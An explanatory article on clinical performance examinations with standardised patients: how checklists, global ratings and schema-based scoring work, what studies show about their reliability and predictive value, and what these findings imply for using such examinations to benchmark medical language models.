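# Clinical performance examinations as benchmarks for medical AI: what they measure about history-taking and diagnostic reasoning

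## Clinical performance examinations and why language models are given them

A clinical performance examination (CPX) is a timed test in which a medical student or doctor manages a simulated patient while somebody, often the person playing the patient, marks the encounter against set criteria. CPX is the usual name in South Korea. Elsewhere the test is usually part of an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a wider format in which examinees rotate through timed stations, each with its own task and marking scheme. Medical schools use these examinations to decide who is ready to graduate, and some countries require them for a licence to practise.

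AI developers and researchers have adapted clinical performance examinations to test language models. These are programs trained on very large amounts of text to reply in text, so they can hold a conversation about someone's symptoms. A good mark seems to be evidence that a model can question a patient and reason to a diagnosis. The strength of that evidence depends partly on what the examination involves for human candidates.

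### The history and the differential diagnosis

When taking a history, a doctor usually asks about the patient's complaint, how it developed, symptoms elsewhere in the body, earlier illnesses and operations, illness in the family, and the patient's circumstances. As the answers come in, the doctor builds a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings, usually ranked by likelihood. Chest pain, for example, could come from angina, where the heart muscle runs short of blood, or a hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach slides up through the diaphragm. Pain on climbing stairs makes angina more likely, and pain on lying down after a meal makes a hernia more likely, so the doctor asks about both. Because the doctor uses the list to choose questions and the answers to reorder the list, it is hard to test history-taking and diagnostic reasoning separately.

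Doctors often cite a small British study as evidence of the importance of the history. In *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis*, Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975) had physicians in general outpatient clinics record the family doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter, then their own diagnosis after taking the history and again after the physical examination. The physicians could name up to three conditions and divided ten points of confidence among them (for example, angina 6, hiatus hernia 4). Two months later, the researchers compared these forms with the diagnosis in the case records. The diagnosis after the history agreed with the final one in 66 of 80 new patients. The physical examination helped in seven patients and laboratory tests in another seven.

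Teachers turned this into a rule that a careful history gives the diagnosis 80% of the time. *Improving Clerkship to Enhance Patients' Quality of care (ICEPACQ)*, a study of how clinicians work up their patients, repeats an estimate of 70–90%. The original result is weaker than the rule. The physicians had read a referral letter before taking the history, and *A is for aphorism*, an article on the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners' website, points out that in 37 of the 80 patients the final diagnosis was the one the referring doctor had already made. The lesson could as well have been that "half the diagnosis is in the referral letter". Those 37 include four patients who still had no diagnosis after two months. Hampton and colleagues also excluded 40 patients referred for high blood pressure, which doctors detect by measuring it, and warned against applying the figure to other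 settings, especially emergencies. They don't say whether a correct diagnosis ranked second or third counted as agreement, which matters a good deal when scoring a list of candidate diagnoses.

The share of diagnoses that are correct after the history can be much lower than four fifths. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* cites work by Leuppi and colleagues on 243 patients with chest symptoms, in which the share was 41%. Even at that rate, a test of diagnostic skill that omits history-taking leaves out a large part of the job.

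### Inside a station

*Could clinical experience during clerkship enhance students' clinical performance?* (Kim and Myung, 2014) describes an examination with the usual format, which fourth-year students at Seoul National University took in August 2012. Students had 16 minutes for each case. The first minute was for an introduction, typically a few lines at the door giving the patient's name, age and complaint and the examinee's task. Students then spent ten minutes with a standardised patient, a person trained to present the same case in the same way to every examinee, with a complaint such as fainting, palpitations, constipation or coughing up blood. The actor knows the whole case but reveals most of it only when asked, so a student who doesn't ask about alcohol won't learn whether the patient drinks. In the last five minutes, students reported the most probable diagnosis.

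American stations have tended to require more writing. SIU School of Medicine's *SCCX Patient Note Case Instructions* allow 15 minutes to read the presenting situation and see the patient, then 10 minutes to write a patient note at a computer. An examinee who thinks the patient needs a rectal or breast examination does not perform it but lists it in the note as a study to order. ECFMG (2013), the body that certifies foreign medical graduates, described the set form of the note in the former US licensing examination. Candidates recorded the relevant history and examination findings, then up to three diagnoses, most likely first, each with the positive and negative findings that supported it. (A negative finding is something the doctor checked for and did not find, such as the absence of fever.) This is about as close as the format comes to recording reasoning, because the examinee has to link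 particular findings to particular conditions. The examination's sponsors suspended it in May 2020 because of the pandemic and in January 2021 gave up on relaunching it (USMLE, 2021).

Who marks the examination varies. In the Korean CPX, the actor fills in a checklist after the student leaves. *Impact of tailored feedback in assessment of communication skills for medical students* (Uhm, Lee and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2010 examination of six 12-minute cases, with a checklist covering history-taking, physical examination and communication. For communication, the actor rated seven statements from 0 to 5, including that the doctor listened sufficiently, gave explanations that were easy to understand and inspired confidence.

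These examinations do not always work smoothly. In a study by Uhm and colleagues, 45 of 87 students disagreed with their communication scores, mostly because nobody had explained them. One student got good marks after telling an actor that she looked young for her age. Others had memorised considerate phrases from teaching manuals and used them at the wrong moment, asking halfway through the consultation whether the hospital had been easy to find. Uhm and colleagues attributed this to the school teaching communication as a list of principles. It is also how one would expect students to behave when they know they are being marked against a checklist.

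### From Patty Dugger to Miller's pyramid

The neurologist Howard Barrows introduced the first standardised patient at the University of Southern California in 1963. UMass Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient* traces the idea to several experiences. As a chief resident in New York, Barrows worked under a senior physician who watched every student examine a patient from beginning to end, on the grounds that nobody else did. Later, a patient who had sat for a neurology board examination told Barrows he had "fixed" a hostile examinee by moving his Babinski sign from one foot to the other. The sign is an upward turn of the big toe that points to damage in the brain or spinal cord.

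A patient had faked a neurological sign out of spite, which suggested that an actor could be taught to do the same. Barrows coached an artist's model, Rose McWilliams, to play "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis. He based the role on a real patient, including her anxiety, and wrote a checklist for McWilliams to complete after each student. Colleagues were unimpressed, and one comment was "Hollywood Invades USC Medical School". Medical schools around the country complained to the dean, even after Barrows and Stephen Abrahamson published the method in 1964.

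Barrows had standardised the patient, and in 1975 Ronald Harden of the University of Dundee and his colleagues standardised the rest of the examination. Traditionally, a pair of examiners had tested a student on a few patients in the ward, often without having watched the student take the history, and the mark depended on which patients and examiners the student got. Harden's students went round a circuit of stations, spending five minutes at each, while examiners at some stations ticked off actions on a list agreed in advance. Students answered questions about a patient only at the next station, when they could no longer go back and check. Harden and his colleagues designed it this way because seeing the questions earlier would have shown students what to look for.

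Such tests are usually classified using George Miller's pyramid, from *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990). The pyramid has four levels: knows, knows how, shows how, and does. *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019) matches each level to a kind of test. Ordinary multiple-choice questions test what someone knows, and essays and problem-solving exercises test whether they know how to apply it. Encounters with standardised patients belong to "shows how", and only observation of real practice reaches "does".

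The top two levels differ partly in whether the doctor knows they are being tested. Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, counts visits by standardised patients to a doctor's surgery as evidence about actual practice, provided the observation is routine or covert. The same actor using the same script in an examination hall would provide evidence about "shows how". Norcini also calls the superiority of evidence from real practice a "sensible but still unproved assumption".

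Witheridge and colleagues make the sharper criticism that the pyramid's upper half is about behaviour. An examiner at a station sees the student's questions and final diagnosis but has to guess at the thinking in between. A student can ask the right question because it was on a memorised list, or name the right disease for a bad reason. Witheridge and colleagues would have students talk through their reasoning before and after the consultation. Their criticism seems fair for any examination that uses only a checklist, but somewhat less fair for one that includes an American-style patient note.

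### South Korea's licensing examination

In 2009 South Korea became the first country in Asia to include a clinical skills test in its medical licensing examination. *Introduction and Administration of the Clinical Skill Test* (Kim, 2010) describes the first round, which ran from 23 September to 1 December in a purpose-built centre in Seoul. Each examinee went through twelve stations. Some were CPX stations, which the standardised patients marked. At the others, medical faculty watched the examinee carry out a procedure on a mannequin or with equipment. The Korean examiners used the name OSCE only for these procedure stations, though Kim and Myung, also in Seoul, call their patient encounters an OSCE. After seeing a patient, examinees wrote down a plan for diagnosis and treatment before the next station. To pass the test, they had to reach a minimum total score and pass a minimum number of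 stations.

Of 3,456 applicants, 3,289 passed the skills test and 167 failed. Of those who failed, 142 passed the written test, which suggests that the skills test screened out people whom the written test alone would have passed. Kim concludes that the two tests have independent characteristics, but "independent" is too strong. About 15% of those who failed the skills test did not pass the written test either, compared with a failure rate of 3% among everyone who took the written test. The results overlap, as expected, because both tests draw on medical knowledge.

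The 2021 redesign focused the examination more on patient encounters. Chung, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *A nationwide survey on the curriculum and educational resources*, report that it dropped the separate technical stations and included essential procedures in some of the 12-minute encounters. They surveyed all 40 of the country's medical schools. Six of them wanted to bring back the written test between stations, or to have some patient records marked, so that assessment would go beyond a checklist. These six also wanted the examination to prioritise competence in real practice over exam-specific performance.

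There is some evidence for that last worry. In Kim and Myung's sample of 130 students, the number of patients a student had physically examined during ward training correlated only weakly with the examination score (0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When asked what had helped most in preparing, 38% of the students named role play with friends, 34% named a guidebook, and a fifth named the ward training.

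### From multiple-choice questions to interviews

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on equal terms. Early medical benchmarks for language models relied heavily on multiple-choice questions in the style of licensing examinations, and by 2023 the best models passed them comfortably.

Such a question might describe a 58-year-old smoker with two hours of chest pain spreading to the left arm, give the blood pressure and the heart tracing, and offer five diagnoses. The model doesn't have to take a history, because the question writer has already picked out the facts that matter, dropped most of those that don't and put the patient's words into medical language. The right answer is also among the options. Picking it gives some evidence about the lower half of Miller's pyramid, but the model starts at roughly the point where the physicians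 in Hampton's clinic had finished talking to the patient.

A person who types "my chest feels funny" supplies none of that. The model has to decide what to ask, including about things the patient would not think to mention, and when to stop. The CPX station was designed around this task. It also has written cases and marking schemes, and has been used on human examinees for decades, so researchers can compare a model's marks with a doctor's.

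Language model evaluations borrow different parts of clinical examinations, and the labels "OSCE-style" and "clinical examination" can cover three quite different set-ups. In the one closest to the original, the model interviews human patient-actors. An interview by typed chat leaves out the physical examination, tone of voice and facial expression, so the marks cover less than a student's would. Actors also have to be hired and trained, which limits the number of consultations.

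Researchers can replace the actor with a simulated patient program, a language model instructed to play the patient from a written case, and run thousands of consultations without hiring anyone. They often also replace the examiner with an automated grader, a language model that marks a transcript or diagnosis against written criteria. The score then depends on the patient program and the grader as well as the model being tested. A low mark may reflect a poor interview, but it may also result from the patient program making up a symptom or the grader failing to recognise a synonym.

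Other researchers give the model a complete written case, with the history, examination findings and perhaps test results, and ask for a differential diagnosis. They may score the list by recall at k, the share of reference diagnoses found among the first k candidates. This is harder than a multiple-choice question because the model doesn't have five options to choose from, and it may show a good deal about how the model uses the facts it is given. The task does not test history-taking, because the model never asks a question.

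## What checklist and schema scores measure in human examinees

Two students can question the same actor, reach the same diagnosis and still get very different marks, because the marks depend on what the examiners count. Depending on the scoring method, a novice can score higher than an experienced doctor. Most stations use a checklist of questions and actions. Many examiners also give an overall judgement, and some schools put most of the weight on the few questions that distinguish one disease from another.

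### How an interview becomes a mark

A checklist score is the share of listed questions or actions that the examinee carried out. Boulet, van Zanten and colleagues (2008), in *Checklist Content on a Standardized Patient Assessment*, describe how a committee of ten physicians and a nurse wrote the lists for an American examination of foreign medical graduates, which ran from 1998 to 2004. The day after some members wrote a case, a member who had not seen it played the doctor and interviewed a trained actor, while colleagues noted each question and step of the physical examination. They then drew up the list based on the encounter and their own views of what mattered. Such lists usually have 15 to 25 items, all of which the actor must remember until the encounter ends.

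Checklist scores do not record the order in which examinees ask questions, and what earns credit depends heavily on the committee that writes the checklist. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, an article in the BMJ, cites a review by Gorter and colleagues of 29 papers. Only 41% of those papers described how the checklist was developed, and only three reported using published evidence.

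Boulet and colleagues asked five physicians, all experienced examiners, to review 215 checklist items from 11 cases in a national examination. All five considered 167 of the items (78%) appropriate to the patient's complaint, including 13 of the 19 in the chest-pain case. Agreement between pairs of physicians averaged 0.21 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure exaggerates the disagreement, because kappa tends to be low when raters give nearly every item the same verdict. Still, about a fifth of the items rewarded things that at least one of the five physicians thought unnecessary.

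A global rating is an examiner's overall judgement of a performance on a scale. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (Khan, Khan and Cho, 2025) describes a scale with five points: unsatisfactory, borderline, pass, good and excellent. An examiner can use a global rating to reward a student whose questions follow from the patient's answers, which a checklist tick can't do. However, two examiners may mean different things by "good".

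Schools often collect both checklist marks and global ratings, and use the ratings to set the pass mark for the checklist. At Leeds, examiners fit a line relating checklist marks to global grades, and the pass mark is the checklist mark that the line predicts for a borderline performance. In *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015) work through a station with 230 students, where 26 passed on the checklist without a clear pass from the examiner and nine failed on the checklist despite getting one. They suggest that such gaps often arise when examiners react to something the checklist leaves out, such as unsafe practice or unprofessional behaviour. Over four years, 15–20% of their stations showed a substantial mismatch between the two marks, a very uneven split of borderline students between passing and failing, or both.

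Schema-based scoring starts from the diseases instead. The word "schema" is confusing here because it has three meanings. A diagnostic schema divides the possible causes of a complaint into groups and lists the findings that separate them. Doctors use it to teach and reason, and it contains no marks. A scoring schema is a set of rules for turning what the examinee says into marks. The rules must specify, for example, whether "Does anything bring the pain on?" earns the point for asking about exertion, and whether the examinee still gets the point if the patient mentions unprompted that climbing stairs brings it on. To programmers, a schema is a data format for storing a case, perhaps with one field for the onset of symptoms and another for medicines. A case file can follow that format without recording which facts matter to the diagnosis.

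In schema-based scoring, examiners first draw up a diagnostic schema that maps the possible causes of the complaint. They then draw up a scoring schema that gives marks for covering the branches of that map and for asking about the findings that distinguish them.

### An invented chest-pain station

Suppose a man of 55 has had chest pain on and off for two weeks. A simple diagnostic schema might have five branches: the heart, the gullet, the lining of the lungs, the chest wall and panic attacks. One question does most of the work for each branch:

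- Does the pain come on with effort and ease with rest? (heart)
- Does it come on after meals or when lying down? (gullet)
- Is it sharper on a deep breath? (lining of the lungs)
- Does pressing on the spot bring it on? (chest wall)
- Does it come with sudden fear and tingling fingers? (panic attacks)

The checklist has these five discriminating items and seven routine ones: when the pain began, how bad it is out of ten, earlier illnesses, current medicines, allergies, alcohol and occupation. The routine questions have other uses (a doctor needs to know about allergies before prescribing anything), but their answers do little to separate the five groups of causes.

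An experienced doctor asks only the five discriminating questions. A novice asks the seven routine questions and one discriminating question, about effort. With one point per item, the novice wins 8 to 5 despite leaving four of the five branches unexplored. If the examiners instead give three points for each discriminating item and one for each routine item, the doctor wins 15 to 10, out of a maximum of 22.

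| Scoring rule | Experienced doctor | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| One point for every item | 5/12 (42%) | 8/12 (67%) |
| Three points for a discriminating item, one for a routine item | 15/22 (68%) | 10/22 (45%) |
| Branches of the schema covered | 5/5 (100%) | 1/5 (20%) |

If a discriminating item is worth *w* points and any other item is worth one, the doctor scores 5*w* and the novice scores 7 + *w*. They tie at *w* = 1.75, and any higher weight puts the doctor ahead, even though neither interview has changed. Somebody has to choose the weight and decide which items count as discriminating, and physicians may well disagree about which items do.

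Weighting doesn't solve the problem of memorised questions. In *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, Chumley (2008) imagines two students who ask a patient with a headache about nausea and changes in vision. One asks because something the patient said suggested migraine, and the other asks out of routine. Both get the same checklist marks, and they would also get the same schema score.

A score based on coverage can also penalize a reasonable decision to skip a question. A doctor who hears that the pain comes on every time the patient climbs the stairs, and goes within two minutes of stopping, might reasonably spend the remaining time on the heart and not ask about tingling fingers, but would lose marks for the omission. To judge whether leaving out a question was sensible or careless, the examiner needs to look at the order of the questions or at what the examinee writes afterwards about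 the findings.

More broadly, Chumley objects that checklists mix items that test different things. The committee writing a checklist agrees most easily on questions that require no knowledge of disease, such as when the symptoms started. It then adds some that do require such knowledge and a few on communication. As a result, a low score doesn't show whether the student lacked knowledge, skill or reasoning. Chumley would keep the actors who play the patients but abandon the checklist, or at least supplement it heavily.

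### Do experienced doctors score worse?

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 clerks (students on clinical placements), 14 residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) and 14 family physicians. Each took part in two 15-minute interviews with standardised patients, and an examiner scored them with both a checklist and a global rating. The family physicians scored lower than the clerks and residents on the checklists but higher on the global ratings. The study measured diagnostic accuracy separately, by asking for a diagnosis two minutes into the interview and again at the end. Accuracy improved in all three groups, with no significant difference between them.

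Worse diagnoses therefore can't explain the physicians' low checklist marks. The physicians also received high global ratings without making detectably better diagnoses, but with 14 people per group and two cases per person, only a large difference would have been detectable.

Chumley gives the usual explanation that experts leave checklist items unticked because they reach a decision in fewer steps. Experts also spend about a third of the interview giving information, making empathic comments and summarising what the patient has said, which a list of questions doesn't record. Adding these behaviours to the checklist may not help much, because when researchers counted them, only the pattern of summaries differed significantly between levels of experience. Much of an interviewer's expertise seems to lie in how they combine the parts of the interview, which is hard to count.

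Many educators took the 1999 result as a general truth about checklists. In a 2019 reply, Wood and Pugh pointed out that this "doctrine" rested mainly on two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations from three rounds of an examination for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Only one station had ratings that rose with training while checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally.

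This is good evidence that checklists can measure progress during training, and it covers far more stations than the study by Hodges and colleagues, but it doesn't quite contradict their finding. The most senior participants in Wood and Pugh's sample were fourth-year residents, whereas the reversal in 1999 was between practising doctors and trainees. Checklist scores could well rise while doctors are learning to be thorough and fall once they know what they can leave out. To test that, researchers would need to examine established physicians on a similar range of stations.

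Examiners who fill in a checklist before giving a global rating may let the checklist total influence their overall judgement, so a fair comparison needs examiners who rate without a checklist. In one study, 57 students went through eight stations with only a single global rating at each, and 39 others did the same stations with detailed checklists. The two methods were equally reliable and correlated about equally with a multiple-choice test. Ratings did better in a study of surgical skills by Regehr and colleagues, who found that experts' ratings were more consistent across stations than checklists and agreed better with independent judgements of the finished operation. Giving the experts a checklist as well didn't improve their ratings. Unlike an operation, however, an interview usually leaves no result that others can inspect.

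*Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a University of Ottawa thesis, used data from 1,587 candidates for a medical licence on two cases, depression and delirium. One physician filled in a checklist, another filled in a rating scale, and both also rated how the candidate interacted with the patient. The rating scales were more internally consistent than the checklists. Their alpha values (a measure of how closely the items on a scale correlate with one another, with 1 as the maximum) were 0.87 for depression and 0.79 for delirium, compared with 0.55 and 0.64 for the checklists. But the rating scale scores correlated most strongly with the ratings for interaction, so the examiners may have been rewarding a good manner with patients rather than what the scales were meant to measure.

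That possibility also applies to the 1999 study, since family physicians with years of practice are presumably good at putting patients at ease. A high global rating is evidence that an experienced observer liked the performance, and a good manner can be part of the reason.

The two marks also agree more closely at some stations than at others. Khan and colleagues compared them for 93 fourth-year students in Saudi Arabia over 20 stations, using R², the share of the variation in one mark that the other accounts for. R² was 0.85 at one history-taking station and 0.40 at another. The same examiner gave both marks, so even the lower figure may overstate the agreement.

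### Cutting the list down

If routine questions let novices outscore experts, examiners could stop giving marks for them. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) tried this with 155 fourth-year students in Chicago in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*. Teachers at four medical schools wrote six cases with about 20 checklist items each. Four clinicians then picked the items that helped to decide between the competing diagnoses, and the researchers scored the same encounters twice, once on the full checklist and once on only those items.

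The short checklists did better than the longer ones on most measures. The actors filled them in more accurately (kappa 0.84 against 0.75), individual items better separated strong students from weak ones (average discrimination 0.42 against 0.28), and internal consistency was higher (0.92 against 0.80). Yudkowsky and colleagues conclude that items "performed without thinking" don't reflect clinical reasoning and add unrelated variation to the scores.

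The first half of that conclusion is plausible, but these figures don't establish it. They show that the short lists gave cleaner and more consistent marks. To show that the marks reflected reasoning, the researchers would have needed to compare them with a separate measure of reasoning, such as the students' explanations of why they asked each question. The short lists also improved consistency from one case to the next only slightly, raising the coefficient from 0.504 to 0.533.

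Boulet and colleagues had found an even smaller effect. When they dropped every item that any of their five physicians considered unnecessary, the average score rose by two percentage points, and the new scores correlated at 0.92 with the old ones. Reliability over 11 cases fell from 0.62 to 0.61. But their test was milder, because it removed only 22% of the items and kept any question that a doctor might reasonably ask, which would include many of the routine questions in the chest-pain example.

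The source of checklist items may matter more than their number. An examination of 45 internal medicine residents in Canada needed 15 stations to reach a reliability of 0.8, and removing non-discriminating items did not change that number. Keeping only discriminating items supported by published evidence reduced it to 11.

American examiners had already moved away from rewarding thoroughness. According to Pell and colleagues, the main US licensing examination dropped its history-taking checklist over concerns that it distinguished poorly between candidates. *Test-taking Reminders for Step 2 Clinical Skills (CS) Examinees*, which ECFMG issued in 2012, warned that unfocused history questions would make it hard to keep to time and might lower the score, whereas under a plain checklist irrelevant questions only take up time.

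### Why an examination needs many stations

A student who does well on one case may do badly on the next, even when both seem to test the same skill. Researchers call this case specificity. Chumley gives the example of two counselling stations meant to test whether a student can help someone change a habit, one with a smoker and one with a patient who wants to lose weight. A student who knows a lot about nicotine dependence and little about diet will do better at the first. Chumley suggests letting students revise the relevant facts beforehand, as many doctors do before seeing a patient, and then marking only the counselling, which should make scores on the two stations agree better.

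The size of the effect is easiest to see from the generalisability coefficient, which estimates how far examinees' average scores reflect lasting differences between them. In its simplest form it is

G = P / (P + E/*n*)

where P is the variance between examinees, E is the variance that comes from how a particular person fares on a particular case (plus random error), and *n* is the number of cases. Adding cases shrinks the second term, so luck with the cases matters less.

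For the 11 cases that Boulet and colleagues studied, G was 0.62, and differences in difficulty between the cases accounted for 32% of the total variation in scores. Using the formula, lasting differences between examinees account for about 9% of the variation and E for about 59%. A single case would therefore have a reliability of only about 0.13. Reaching 0.8, a common target for examinations with serious consequences, would take 27 cases. At 15 minutes each, those cases would require nearly seven hours with patients, not counting time to write notes.

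By the same calculation, Yudkowsky's short checklists would need about 21 cases to reach 0.8, compared with about 24 for the long checklists. Discriminating items help, but examinees still have to see many patients. Newble (2004), in *Techniques for measuring clinical competence*, also names the need for long examinations as a particular concern.

Some shorter examinations appear to do better. Khan and colleagues report alpha values of 0.85 and 0.81 for two examinations with ten stations each. Reliability depends partly on who takes the test, because examinees are easier to rank when their abilities differ widely, so a figure from one school doesn't carry over to another. A high coefficient also shows only that the examination ranks people consistently, and that ranking could reflect how many routine questions they remember to ask.

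### Do the scores predict anything about practice?

*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed all 3,424 doctors who took Canada's national clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, patients had filed 1,116 complaints against them with the medical regulators, who upheld 696 after investigation. About one doctor in six had at least one upheld complaint.

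In the examination's 20 cases, physicians watched each encounter and used a checklist to score history-taking and physical examination, which gave a "data acquisition" score. They assessed communication in only three or four cases, chosen because the conversation was the difficult part, such as discussing a terminally ill patient's refusal of treatment. After the encounters, candidates also wrote short answers about diagnosis and management for a "problem-solving" score. They had earlier taken a written examination with about 450 multiple-choice questions and a set of "key feature" problems, which test only decisions where a mistake could affect the patient's outcome.

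For each measure, the table gives the complaint rate of doctors who scored two standard deviations lower, divided by the rate of those who scored higher. A value of 1 means no relationship between scores and complaints. Tamblyn and colleagues adjusted the figures for the doctor's sex, specialty, province and country of training.

| Score | Reliability | All upheld complaints | Complaints about quality of care |
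|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 0.41 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Data acquisition (checklist) | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Problem-solving after the encounter | 0.54 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Written multiple-choice questions | 0.91 | 1.25 | 1.29 (not significant) |
| Written key-feature problems | 0.64 | 1.51 | 1.77 |

The communication score predicted complaints even though it was the least reliable of the five scores. Doctors in the lowest quarter on communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 in the highest quarter. The checklist score for history-taking and physical examination did not predict complaints. Poor reliability can't explain this, because the checklist score was more reliable than the communication score and about as reliable as the key-feature score, which was the best predictor.

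Tamblyn and colleagues think the difference comes from how the examiners chose the items. The writers of key-feature problems looked for points where doctors make mistakes that harm patients. The checklists did not focus on those points, and the researchers suggest rewriting them to do so. Yudkowsky gives much the same advice, but theirs has the advantage of being based on results from years after the test.

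Complaints are a rough measure of history-taking, though. Patients readily notice rudeness but may never learn that a doctor failed to ask about chest pain when climbing stairs. Only 32 of the 696 upheld complaints were about inadequate assessment of the patient. The study found a relative rate of 0.98 for complaints, but it could easily have missed a real link between poor history-taking and missed diagnoses.

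An American study avoided this problem by using a more closely related outcome. In *Evaluating Validity Evidence for USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Data Gathering*, Cuddy, Winward and colleagues (2016) studied 6,306 doctors who had taken Step 2 Clinical Skills, the part of the US licensing examination with standardised patients, in 2005. They compared the doctors' scores with ratings of their history-taking and physical examination in the first year of residency. The data-gathering score had no relationship with either rating after adjustment for other licensing scores. The data-interpretation score, which came from the patient note, predicted both ratings.

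What candidates wrote about the findings predicted later ratings of their history-taking better than the record of the history itself. The note may capture the reasoning that good questioning depends on. Another possible explanation is that supervisors often judge a resident's history from how the resident later presents the case, which resembles writing the note. Chumley similarly questions how valid a supervisor's evaluation is if the supervisor hasn't watched the student. The study can't show which explanation is right, but neither gives much support to the checklist as a measure of history-taking.

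There is better evidence that scores on whole examinations predict performance in practice. *Medical Council of Canada Qualifying Examinations and performance in future practice* (Wenghofer and Boulet, 2022) reviews research linking the Canadian examinations to outcomes including prescribing, control of blood pressure and breast-cancer screening. Doctors with higher scores generally did better, in some studies seven to ten years later. The links also made clinical sense. For example, doctors with better communication scores had more patients who went for mammograms.

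In their review, Wenghofer and Boulet note that researchers often left out the data-acquisition and problem-solving scores, and that these scores were generally less predictive when included. This unflattering finding is more credible because the review was commissioned to help plan the future of the examinations, and Boulet had been interim director of assessment at the council that runs them. Sherbino and colleagues tested doctors on computer-based cases immediately after the clinical examination and found that diagnostic accuracy was related to problem-solving in the written test but not to data acquisition.

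People who never pass a licensing examination usually don't practise, so none of these studies can measure how they would have treated patients. The studies compare only doctors who passed with higher scores to those who passed with lower scores, which probably makes the examinations look less predictive than they are.

### The end of Step 2 Clinical Skills

After the pandemic halted Step 2 Clinical Skills, its sponsors gave themselves 12 to 18 months to replace it with an "appreciably better" examination that candidates could take online. Two officials, David Johnson and Chris Feddock, explained in a podcast why the sponsors gave up (USMLE, 2021). Candidates had long objected to the fee and to travelling to one of six cities. An online version raised problems with internet connections, supervision and equal access, and the teams concluded that they could not make a sufficiently better examination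 in time. Johnson said that no single factor was decisive, and mentioned COVID, the cost and perceptions of the examination's value.

Neither official cited evidence that the scores had failed to predict performance, so the closure shouldn't be taken as a judgement on examinations with standardised patients. *Perceived Utility of the USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Examination*, a survey of residency programme directors, found that they relied on a national assessment of clinical skills when selecting applicants and wanted more detailed score reports.

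After ending its clinical skills examination, USMLE pointed to the computer-based case simulations and communication questions in its other examinations, but conceded that these did not replace it. None of these requires candidates to interview a person. Canada has also stopped its clinical skills examination. Wenghofer and Boulet propose comparing doctors who took the Canadian examination with those who did not, on complaints and performance in residency. They expect that communication may suffer and that complaints to regulators may rise as a result.

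## The assumptions behind applying examination criteria to AI systems

The follow-up studies in Canada and the United States compared doctors who had all been through medical school. A language model can get the same mark at the same station without that training, so the studies don't show whether its mark predicts anything. One can split the reasoning from a mark to a decision into steps, then check whether each step holds for people and for models, to see which parts of the human evidence apply to models.

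### Four steps from an interview to a decision

Medical educators often use a framework by Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, to judge whether test scores are valid for a particular purpose. In Kane's account, validity belongs to a particular use of the scores rather than to the test itself, and anyone proposing that use has to state the assumptions behind it and test the most doubtful ones. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, compare this with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, which is useful for following patients after treatment but much less so for screening, because many men without cancer have high readings and go on to have unnecessary biopsies.

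Kane names four inferences. Scoring converts what the examinee did into a mark. Generalisation uses the marks at these stations to infer how the examinee would do at all the stations the examiners could have set. Extrapolation goes from performance on the test to performance with real patients, and the last inference goes from that expected performance to a decision, such as granting a licence.

| Inference | What it needs for a person | What it needs for a language model |
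|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A checklist that rewards the right actions, and markers who apply it accurately | The same, plus a patient program that keeps to the case if no actor takes part |
| Generalisation | Enough varied stations for luck with the cases to average out | A fresh estimate of how far results vary between cases, between repeated runs and between versions of the instructions |
| Extrapolation | Evidence that people who do better with actors also do better with patients | The same evidence for models, in the product that people will actually use |
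| Decision | A pass mark that separates those ready for the next stage from those who are not | A pass mark tied to a defined job, with a known amount of supervision |

Dizon, Malcolm and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the validity of an OSCE*, worked through all four for an examination with five stations on rare hormonal conditions. Ten residents took it, five specialising in hormonal disease and five juniors in general internal medicine. For scoring, specialists wrote and reviewed the checklists. For generalisation, the researchers calculated a reliability of 0.74 and estimated that seven stations would raise it to 0.80. For extrapolation, they showed that the specialist residents averaged 69% and the juniors 42%. All the specialist residents and none of the juniors reached the pass mark of 59%.

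Extrapolation is the weakest step here. The examination separated people who had studied these conditions from people who mostly hadn't met them, but a written quiz might have done the same. The researchers also did not compare the scores with how anyone treated real patients. Kane holds that strong evidence for one step can't make up for weak evidence at another. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that studies that are each sound may not form a connected argument. For example, one study might find that a model interviews actors well, and another that doctors make fewer mistakes with a product built on that model. If the product has different instructions and a doctor checks its output, the first finding does not support the second.

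Dai, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Kane's argument-based validity framework*, find the four-inference version limited and look to language testing for ways to expand it. The four-inference version is still detailed enough to locate the problems with language models. Cook and Hatala write that, strictly, validity evidence applies only to the purpose, context and group of learners for which researchers collected it. In practice, educators borrow evidence from similar settings after considering the differences, and there are many to consider between medical students and language models.

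### Skills that go together in people

An examination with a dozen stations samples only a few of the hundreds of possible complaints. Examiners can also leave out skills that they expect every candidate to have. Checklists don't usually give points for remembering what the patient said three minutes ago, or for not inventing a test result, because medical students rarely fail at either. Language models sometimes fail at these, so a high mark leaves more uncertainty about a model's clinical ability than about a student's.

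Something similar has happened in law. Language models did well on the bar examination, but examiners have little reason to check whether candidates invent precedents. The position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the models' results with the case of three lawyers whom a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing court cases that an AI system had made up.

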